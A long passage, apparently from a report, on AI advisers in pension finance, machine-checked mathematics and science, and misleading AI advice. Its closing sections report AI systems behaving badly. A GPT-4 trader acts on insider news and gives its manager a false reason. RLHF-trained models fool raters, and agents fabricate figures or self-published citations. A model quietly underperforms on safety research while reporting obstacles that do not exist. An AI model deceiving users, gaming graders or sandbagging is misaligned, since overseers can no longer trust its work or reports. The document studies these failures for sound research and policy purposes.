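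Before a crash happens, trustees can use the fund's holdings to calculate how much it would lose if, say, share prices fell by 40 percent.

### Checking a trade before placing it

Barbieri and colleagues argue that investors should check whether they can carry out a recommendation before they consider its return. Their software turns the advice into specific orders and runs fixed checks on them. These include whether the investor has enough cash, whether the rules allow the investment, whether any holding would become too large, and whether every fact the adviser cites appears in the data it received.

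Some errors are easy to miss. Suppose a broker charges $2.50 for every $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order. An investor with $900 pays $2.50 to place one order but $5 to place two orders of $450. To keep the fee to 1 percent or less of each order, the investor must also make each order at least $250.

The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24 difficult scenarios of this kind, giving each scenario to each model three times. The table shows how often the advice satisfied all the rules.

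| What the model received | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario only | 60 percent | 53 percent |
| The rules in words as well | 58 percent | 57 percent |
| The fee calculations already done | 100 percent | 99 percent |

Without help, GPT-5.5 made only arithmetic errors, while Opus 4.8 often failed because it gave no amounts. The models had no tools and might have done much better with a calculator. Either way, ordinary software can easily do the sums and check the orders.

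The same method shows why agreement with a trusted adviser is not enough. The researchers wrote a deliberately flawed program whose investment choices averaged 94 percent agreement with those of their reference method. The program still broke a rule in 42 percent of its runs, for example by splitting orders wastefully.

Software can also catch a trade that looks good only in isolation. In one example, buying the highest-scoring share would have raised the portfolio's exposure to a single theme from 23.0 to 30.7 percent, so the software chose a slightly lower-scoring share in another industry.

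A pension fund could use similar checks to confirm that a trade leaves enough cash for next year's pensions. Like a cap on holdings, these checks do not show whether the trade is a good one. They also cannot establish that the system's stated reasons are its real ones. This matters because an AI trader in an experiment by Apollo Research concealed why it had made a trade.

### How sensible advice can cause a crash

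A trade can pass every check at one fund and still be dangerous if hundreds of funds make it at once. This could happen as follows:

1. Bad news lowers share prices.
2. AI advisers at many funds calculate that shares have become riskier, and recommend selling some.
3. The funds sell, and prices fall further.
4. The fall makes shares look riskier still and pushes some funds past their limits on losses.
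5. The advisers recommend more sales, while investors who might have bought wait for prices to settle.

Suppose the news itself lowers prices by 5 percent, and each further 1 percent fall triggers sales that lower prices by another *m* percent. In this simple model, as long as *m* is below 1,

total fall = 5 ÷ (1 − m) percent

If funds with a quarter of the market's money follow the adviser, *m* might be 0.2, and prices fall by 6.25 percent. If *m* grows in proportion to the number of users, it reaches 0.8 when every fund follows the adviser, and prices fall by 25 percent. The advice is the same in both cases, so no trustee could find the problem by studying it.

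Investors with similar strategies can move markets even without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that hedge funds with large debts pursue similar strategies in many government bond markets, and that their sales seem to have contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. AI could make such episodes faster. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warns that widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if each system works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

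Reliance on the same few suppliers increases the risk. In a survey of British financial firms, the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54 percent of reported supplier relationships, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). But members of an expert group noted in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause several firms to fail together even when their models differ.

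### Simulated panics and collusion

In May 2026 the European Central Bank published Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues' *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which describes simulations of AI investors in a mutual fund. The article gives its authors' views and does not speak for the bank. The design comes from Anand and colleagues' *Ex Machina*, a longer working paper. Of the fund's 50 investors, 30 can either redeem their share now for 1 unit of money or stay. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

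(50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.7, staying pays 1.40 if nobody redeems but only 0.92 if the other 29 do. Each investor should therefore do whatever the others are likely to do. Below 0.5, redeeming is always better, and above about 0.77, staying is.

The researchers compared two kinds of AI. Q-learning learns by trial and error which action pays best. DeepSeek's R1, a large language model, reasoned from a written description of the situation. In one version of the game, the fund paid investors who stayed either the full amount, with probability θ, or nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, so in theory the behaviour should have been the same too.

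The Q-learning investors nevertheless all redeemed, even when the fund was strong. Each time an investor stayed and lost everything, it lowered its estimate of the value of staying. It then stayed less often, so it had fewer chances to learn that staying usually paid. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too.

The language models never redeemed their shares when the fund was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, they reached different conclusions about what the others would do, although all had the same instructions. They became more consistent when each received slightly different private information about the fund, which gave them a basis for choosing between equally plausible expectations. So investors who share a model will not necessarily act alike, and the number of firms using the same supplier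 is only a rough measure of the danger.

Trading algorithms can also coordinate in ways that benefit them at other investors' expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated algorithms with private information about an asset's value. An algorithm that trades heavily reveals its information through the price, so the algorithms all earn more if each trades less. They learned to limit their trading without communicating or being instructed to collude.

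The algorithms learned to hold back from heavy trading in two ways. In some markets they learned to punish each other by trading heavily after a price movement that suggested another algorithm had stopped holding back. In others, they permanently avoided heavy trading after a few bad results, much like the hot stove effect. Either way, prices reflected less of the algorithms' information. A regulator would find no evidence of an agreement in the firms' messages.

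These simulations show that panics and collusion can arise without faulty software or bad intentions, but not how likely they are in real markets. The simulated investors in Anand and colleagues' study had only two choices, and no bargain hunters, central bank or human managers could intervene. Real firms might also train their systems on much richer data, or correct obvious mistakes before using them. The Bank of England is studying more realistic cases in Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. But even a detailed simulation depends on assumptions about how people will respond.

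### What firms allow and regulators ask for

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of AI in British finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions about AI agents.

| What firms use AI agents for | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting human decisions | 80 percent |
| Acting within fixed rules | 46 percent |
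| Acting with human approval for certain actions | 22 percent |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2 percent |

At most 9 percent expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times.

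The survey covers only firms that chose to answer, and it provides little information about older kinds of automation. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that machine-learning algorithms already account for 60 to 70 percent of share trading in the United States and other major markets. A firm that uses such algorithms to trade can therefore truthfully report that it has no autonomous AI agents.

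Oversight of suppliers also looks weak. Legal 500 reports that 81 percent of firms relied on supplier assurances and contracts for their most important third-party AI systems. According to 凤凰网, just 24 percent said they understood such systems in depth. Only about half said they monitored their AI continuously.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published 12 non-binding recommended practices in October 2026. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report, adds that the amount of oversight should depend on the task's importance and risk and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

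CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported in June that an earlier draft had suggested approval for transactions above a certain size. A simple limit is easy to get around, even by accident. If trades above £1 million need approval, an agent that splits a £1.5 million sale into two equal parts needs none. The firm would have to add up related trades before applying the limit. Even then, the firm would miss the larger danger if a hundred other firms were each selling £900,000 of the same shares.

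The draft had also said that firms could treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel rules to them. The final version improves on this by dropping the idea and warning that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Firms promote a trader with a good record partly because they understand how people behave when given more responsibility, but they have no such experience with a new AI model. Copies of the same model could also all make the same mistake at once, which is unlikely with human traders.

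### Human approval at trading speed

An AI system that places ten orders a second would place 234,000 in a trading day of six and a half hours. A person who spent 30 seconds on each could review 780 of them, or one in 300, and most of the others would go through before anyone could review them. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent "is unlikely to be realistic".

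According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants wanted risk managers to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. Trading happens too fast for people to approve each trade, so they can only approve limits in advance, such as the largest position and the largest daily loss, and let software enforce them. People can still investigate afterwards and change the limits.

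Limits at each firm do not prevent many firms from selling at once, so Breeden raised the possibility of switches that would restrict or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. A pause gives people time to find out whether the news justifies the fall, but it also prevents investors who need cash from selling, and some may rush to sell beforehand if they expect one. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Buyers and sellers could become even scarcer if many firms switched off their agents at once.

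A pension fund seldom needs to trade quickly. Its trustees could require a week's wait before any large change and spread the sales over several months. During that time they could check the orders, calculate the losses in a crash and ask whether other funds were receiving the same advice. The fund would sometimes get a worse price because of the delay, but a recommendation based on the next 20 years of pension payments should still be sound a week later.

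## Science: machine-checked proofs and claims that need experiments

Pension trustees may wait decades to learn whether their adviser was right, but a proof assistant such as Lean can check a new proof the same day. Checking a new proof by reading it can take experts months or even years, according to Meta's *Advancing Science Together* (2026).

### How Lean checks a proof

Take the claim that the square of every even number is even. On paper the proof is one line: an even number *n* is 2*k* for some whole number *k*, so *n*² = 4*k*² = 2 × (2*k*²), which is also even. In Lean it works as follows:

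1. Someone writes the definitions and the claim in Lean's language. Here "even" means "equal to 2 times some whole number".
2. The prover, which can be a person or an AI system, supplies the whole number that makes *n*² even, 2*k*², and the algebra to show that it fits.
3. Lean translates this into elementary logical steps.
4. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or theorems the kernel has already checked.

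Mathematicians have to trust the proof checker's kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof. They can therefore rely on a million-step proof that nobody has read. Provers can also build on earlier work, such as Meta's ATLAS library, which covers 26 textbooks and contains more than 45,000 computer-checked definitions and results.

An unfinished Lean proof is easy to spot because authors mark missing steps with "sorry" and Lean flags every use. In August 2026 OpenAI released its model Astra's solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean proofs contain no "sorry".

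### What people still have to check

People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, and familiar notation can mislead them. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. If someone used this subtraction to define a pension fund's surplus as assets minus liabilities, any deficit would come out as 0.

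A statement can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, since there are no such primes. The problem is much harder to notice when the list of assumptions is long and technical.

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalise an important AI result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The first team used an automated system to write the proof in Lean, but Lean's libraries lacked the number theory it needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. The second team completed a formal proof by assuming the two deepest results it needed. This is legitimate because the theorem states those assumptions openly.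 However, a reader who only searched for "sorry", Lean's marker for an unproved step, could miss both the first team's placeholders and the second team's assumptions.

Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found published solutions that the mathematician who kept the list did not know about.

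These checks take far less work than reading the whole proof, but they require someone who knows the subject. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the staff who helped formalise Astra's proofs take responsibility for their correctness, although the model produced the arguments.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how much work can remain after a successful check. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying all the assignments takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in 2^(εn) steps.

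OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that disproves this. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the number of steps as

steps = 2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

for some constant *C*. As *n* grows, log log n ÷ √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*.

OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and the company checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's Spanish-language report *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's Czech report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the paper does. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but anyone who needs the paper's exact figure has to check that part separately.

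The hypothesis has more than one formal version. *Running-Time Lower Bounds* (2026) distinguishes the original, which is false if every ε has an algorithm that beats it, from a "uniform" version, which is false only if a single algorithm beats every ε. The new algorithms refute both. A reader of the Lean text would also have to check how it defines an algorithm. If the definition accidentally allowed a different program for each *n*, each program could store the answers to every puzzle of its size, and the theorem would be true but useless.

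#### After the check

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT organised a group to study OpenAI's proof, though they wrote that nobody should treat their involvement as certification. Lance Fortnow reported that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A simpler proof helps people see why the theorem is true and what else the method might solve, though it does not make the theorem more certain.

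Brunner and colleagues found that most of the hundreds of results that had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis need only a small change after its refutation, though a WIRED headline had called decades of research "irrelevant". An older, weaker conjecture can take the hypothesis's place. Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990 that the exponent cannot fall as low as a power such as n^0.99, and the new algorithms do not contradict this. For one version of the puzzle, the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that the exponent must grow at least as fast as n^0.5, and the older conjecture still rules out n^0.49.

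The theorem also does not establish whether the new algorithms are useful in practice. Even without the constant *C*, the exponent is still 0.66 × n when *n* is 2^100, which is already an impractically large puzzle. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best existing ones only at about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables, or 2^(8.6 billion) with improvements. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. An engineer who uses 3-SAT software to look for faults in computer chips therefore has no reason to switch to the new algorithms.

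### Results with practical stakes

The gap between a theorem and its consequences matters more when the theorem describes an attack on encryption. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and Lean checked the proofs. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponential time.

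That growth rate does not determine how many steps the attack would need against a key of the size people use. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. But the panel expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets the standards, said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

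Both responses are expert judgements, so they are less certain than the theorems and may need revision. A hospital that must keep its records secret for 30 years has to consider future attacks as well as this one. Lean cannot check a forecast of how quickly attacks will improve.

Cryptographers faced a similar question in July 2026, when Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that nobody was using HAWK, though it was well on its way to becoming a standard. The attack was therefore a setback for HAWK's designers but didn't threaten anyone's messages. It still takes exponential time, but it roughly halves HAWK's security in bits. A scheme designed to withstand 2^128 steps would withstand only 2^64, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. The attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme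 that relies on a different hard problem.

The choice of assessors matters too. OpenAI appointed outside groups to study its October results in computer science and physics. The members work unpaid, sign no confidentiality agreements and publish their own conclusions, according to Kopalnia Wiedzy's Polish report *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?* These terms protect their independence, but Enter.co reports that a panel of mathematicians had advised companies against choosing reviewers in advance, because it gives some researchers earlier access than others.

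### Calculations in physics

Physicists often want a number or a formula instead of a proof. In *TheoPhysEval*, published in October 2026, Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per calculation. Several of its answers counted as wrong until the researchers found errors in the human solutions.

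Medical tests have the same problem with answer keys, but physicists can settle a disagreement more easily by repeating the calculation or trying a special case whose answer they already know.

A correct calculation shows only what a theory implies, and the theory may not describe the world. Park proposes that AI systems reasoning about important decisions should have to state the claims that matter most in a form that software can check. Park accepts that a valid proof can start from false premises. For example, a pension fund's adviser could prove that the fund's bonds will cover the next ten years of pensions if every borrower repays, but the trustees would still need evidence that the borrowers will repay.

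### From a prediction to a drug

For a drug candidate, the evidence comes from a series of experiments, each of which can show that the prediction was wrong.

| Stage | What researchers learn | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer prediction | The molecule should affect the disease. | The model may be wrong about this kind of molecule. |
| Cells in a laboratory | It changes the cells as predicted. | A dish of cells lacks the rest of the body. |
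| Animals | It works in a living body at a tolerable dose. | Animals and people can react differently. |
| Small human trials | People tolerate it. | There are too few patients to show a benefit. |
| Large human trials | Patients do better with it. | Rare harms may appear only after the drug is on sale. |

Researchers similarly have to make a new material, measure its properties, and then see whether it works in a battery or a building. Meta says that its UMA models identified many of the crystal forms that drug molecules can take, which affect how a pill dissolves. But a chemist still has to grow the crystals, and a predicted form may be very difficult to make.

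Robin, an AI research system from the non-profit FutureHouse, has taken a drug candidate through the first two stages. It proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. According to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program*, human researchers carried out the laboratory experiments. Ripasudil helped cultured cells of the kind that support the retina to clear away debris. Doctors already know a good deal about the drug's safety from glaucoma patients, which should make later tests easier. Only a trial in people with macular degeneration can show whether it preserves their sight.

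Researchers can also test an AI system on a question that people have just answered. Google says its Co-Scientist took two days to produce a hypothesis that matched a mechanism a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. A match like this is good evidence of ability if the answer was not in the training data. The test needs no new experiments, but it only works for discoveries that people have already made.

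The number of experiments a laboratory can run limits how much it gains from AI. Suppose it can test 100 drug candidates a year, and one in 100 works. If an AI system suggests 100,000 more candidates of the same quality, the laboratory still finds one drug a year. If one in ten of the system's suggestions works, the laboratory finds ten. In mathematics, more suggestions can help even if most are wrong, because Lean can reject faulty proofs with little computation.

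### More results than people can read

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 papers by an internal model that solved at least 372 long-standing problems. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company tried about 4,000 problems and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. Only 127 of the solutions came with formal proofs. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) counts three withdrawn papers, none of which had a Lean proof.

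If one expert needed two months to check each of the other 245 solutions, checking them all would take about 40 years, whereas the model could have produced them one after another in a month. More experts could share the work, but few people understand any one of these problems well enough to check a solution. The obvious remedy is for AI developers to supply a formal proof with every result.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted by the LessWrong writer djbinder in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 through 2025. After the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) remarked that "the endless buffet continues" while researchers struggle to absorb the earlier results.

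Experimental research has no equivalent of Lean to help check the large number of papers that AI can write. An AI system called FARS wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a tool that maps such papers by topic, novelty and review score, so that people can decide which to read. An automated reviewer had rated about three-quarters of the 103 papers in the study as acceptable. The weaker papers tended to omit related work, compare their method with poor alternatives and use too few statistical tests.

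R&D World describes another test in which human reviewers were much harsher. Researchers gave AI agents six days to investigate questions from two of the researchers' unpublished papers, then scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The two tests used different systems and scales, so they do not show that the automated scores were wrong. But a laboratory that used only those scores to choose what to read could not find out whether they were wrong, especially if a model had done poor work on purpose.

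### Comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing whether people understand the work they approve. Their proposal is for AI companies, several of which say that AI already writes at least three-quarters of their new code. An audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models.
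2. They study it, then question the people responsible, who have to answer without help from AI.
3. They grade the answers. The group as a whole must know the design and the behaviour of the code thoroughly, and be familiar with the main results.
4. If the group fails, it stops developing the work, and the company holds back any release that depends on it, until the group can explain it.
5. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

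Auditors need to examine only a sample. Suppose they choose 5 percent of the work at random, and a team does not understand 20 percent of what it approves. Each piece of work then has a 1 percent chance of failing an audit. The chance of at least one failure is 63 percent after 100 pieces and 95 percent after 300. The audits would probably expose a careless team but miss any particular mistake.

The proposal's strength is that it sets a consequence in advance. A company that only measured understanding could watch it decline and do nothing. The evidence that audits would help is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less prone to automation bias.

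A team can pass an audit and still be wrong, because people can understand a mistaken argument. With a superintelligent adviser, teams would more often fail audits on work that was correct. Bodkin and colleagues already make one exception by not requiring anyone to explain an AI model's inner workings beyond what the field knows. If AI research went far beyond human understanding, companies would have to stop using much of it or make many more exceptions.

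### Is a verified result enough?

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They think people should use its answers. But they also hold that one essential aim of science is lasting human understanding, shared across a community and in service of human ends, which the oracle would not provide. They therefore propose a test with two parts, or "prongs", for giving a research task to AI:

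- The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and challenge the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
- Accountable people must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Repeating an analysis to see whether it gives the same result easily passes the test, but letting the AI decide what the result means does not, because the researchers would be accepting its interpretation on trust. AI may rank thousands of drug candidates, but a named researcher must be accountable for the choice, explain it and have real authority to reject the AI's top-ranked candidate.

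Heidari and Mohseni call a finding "verified" once scientists have checked it by an accepted method, and "understood" once people can also explain, defend and challenge it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a result between the two. Yuen proved a theorem in 2016 but left open a stronger version, which an OpenAI model has now proved. Yuen presumes the proof is correct, partly because there is a version in the proof assistant Lean, but needs time to digest it. Under Heidari and Mohseni's rules, researchers would label such results in their papers and state when an argument depends on one. Funders would pay people to explain the results, starting with those that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

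Many mathematicians object to how AI companies produce results. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes an open letter in which more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the field's highest honour, warned that the companies' race threatens the purpose of mathematics. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter. The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release "a demonstration of power" in a statement that the mathematician Terence Tao shared, according to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*. Jordana Cepelewicz, an editor at Quanta Magazine, argues in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) that mathematicians value problems for the ideas they find on the way, whereas AI models "just skip to the end". The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Impagliazzo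 would have preferred a person to refute his hypothesis and explain their thinking.

The opposing view is that a true result is useful whether or not anyone understands it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. If AI could cure a disease years sooner, insisting that people understand every step would lead to more deaths. Heidari and Mohseni largely accept this. They would let doctors use an unexplained drug that had succeeded in trials, and would even let a democratic process suspend the first part of their test in an emergency. They also concede that money spent on explaining a working treatment cannot be spent on finding the next one.

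Scientists also rely on experts and software they do not fully understand, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that someone in the community usually does understand them and can answer questions. In the 1970s, Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody could read through all the cases, but people had designed the strategy and could understand the program, whereas an AI system's proof may not follow any strategy that people know.

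Verification is enough to justify using a result when people use exactly what they verified. A theorem remains true in a new setting if its assumptions still hold, so a programmer can safely use a formally verified algorithm without knowing why it works. The mathematicians' objection is mainly about the purpose of mathematics, so it gives no reason to doubt the proofs, though it is a good reason to fund people who explain them.

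Understanding has more practical value for drugs, because doctors often use them in ways that trials haven't tested. Suppose a drug helped adults in a trial, and a doctor wants to give it to a child who takes other medicines. The trial included no such patients. Someone who knew how the drug worked could predict whether it would interact with the other medicines, or whether a child's body would break it down more slowly. Without that knowledge, the doctor would have to wait for another trial or trust the adviser's prediction.

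## Advisers that mislead

A doctor who has to trust an adviser's prediction needs the adviser to report what it has worked out. A very capable AI system can fail at this for at least four reasons. It may state a guess as if it were knowledge. It may tell users what they want to hear. Its training may have rewarded answers that convinced the people grading them, whether or not the answers were right. Or it may have an aim that its users don't know about and give advice that serves that aim.

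The table shows how each cause might affect a pension fund's adviser that recommends selling shares to buy bonds.

| Cause | What the system does | What greater ability changes |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error | It has little evidence about future inflation but states a precise forecast. | It makes fewer errors, but people find them harder to spot. |
| Flattery | It finds reasons for bonds because the chair of the trustees likes bonds. | The reasons sound better. |
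| Learning to win approval | It writes the kind of report that people rated highly during its training. | The report hides its weak points better. |
| Hidden aim | It recommends bonds to serve some other goal and gives the trustees a different reason. | It has more ways to serve that goal unnoticed. |

### Confident error

The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often language models guess when they don't know a fact. It calls the result the hallucination rate:

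hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

In autumn 2026 the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon scores 54 and Opus 5.5 scores 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon gets about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, while Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. When Opus gives an answer, it is wrong about one time in five, compared with one in 14 for Carbon. A doctor who cannot look up the answer may therefore be better off with Carbon, even though it gets fewer questions right.

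Models have improved at this. When Artificial Analysis launched the 6,000-question test in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Developers can discourage guessing by penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing, guessing can only raise the score. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the score on average only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent, and if it loses nine points, only above 90 percent. A hospital might want the stricter marking for drug doses. But the marker has to know the right answers, so this remedy works best on questions of fact.

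### Flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied flattery in personal advice. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better and trusted the system more. Developers who train AI systems on users' ratings will therefore tend to produce more flattery without intending to.

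An AI adviser could also defer to a doctor's diagnosis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, the AI's list included all of the doctor's diagnoses far more often when the doctor answered first. This may partly reflect sensible use of the doctor's knowledge and partly deference.

Reviewers can test for flattery without knowing the right answer. They give the system the same case twice, with a note that the doctor suspects pneumonia the first time and a blood clot the second. If the recommendation follows the note, it depends too much on the doctor's opinion. Reviewers need to design the test carefully, because some preferences should change the advice. For example, a patient's dread of surgery is a good reason to recommend a drug.

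### Learning to win approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what this does when the raters can make mistakes. They used programming problems and questions about long texts, and gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer.

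After the training, people approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the texts and 18.3 points on the programs. Without being asked to, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people wrote for them.

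Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Then 69 percent of approved answers are right. If approval of wrong answers rises by 24 points, that share falls to 58 percent, while the overall approval rate climbs from 65 to 77 percent. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think the system had improved.

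The models in that experiment are old and the raters were in a hurry, but newer systems also satisfy the wording of a task in ways that defeat its purpose. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to list lakes above a certain size and cite a web page for its answer. It had the right lakes but no page to cite, so it published its answer online and cited that. Another model could not find earnings figures for a county in California, so it invented some and attributed them to a legitimate source. A reviewer who checked both sources would catch the invented figures but accept the lake citation, because that page existed and matched the answer.

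### Hidden aims and withheld effort

The AI trader mentioned earlier, which concealed its reasons, comes from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. The researchers had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a struggling firm. Its manager demanded better results, and a colleague then let slip news of a merger that was not yet public. The manager had made clear that trading on such information was unacceptable. GPT-4 made the trade in roughly three out of four runs, and in about nine out of ten of those it gave the manager a false reason. The researchers could tell the reason was false because the model wrote out its reasoning where the simulated manager could not see it.

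The scenario was artificial and put the model under strong pressure to make a bad decision. It showed that a model could hide its reasons from a user without being told to, but not how often this would happen in ordinary work.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in ordinary work its GPT-6 Astra model did less on safety research than on other research, often without disclosing it. Staff had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models was stuck for days until the researcher switched to a different model.

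To test the suspicion, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese report by IT之家, the code in each pair did the same thing, and only the names, comments and documentation differed. One version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

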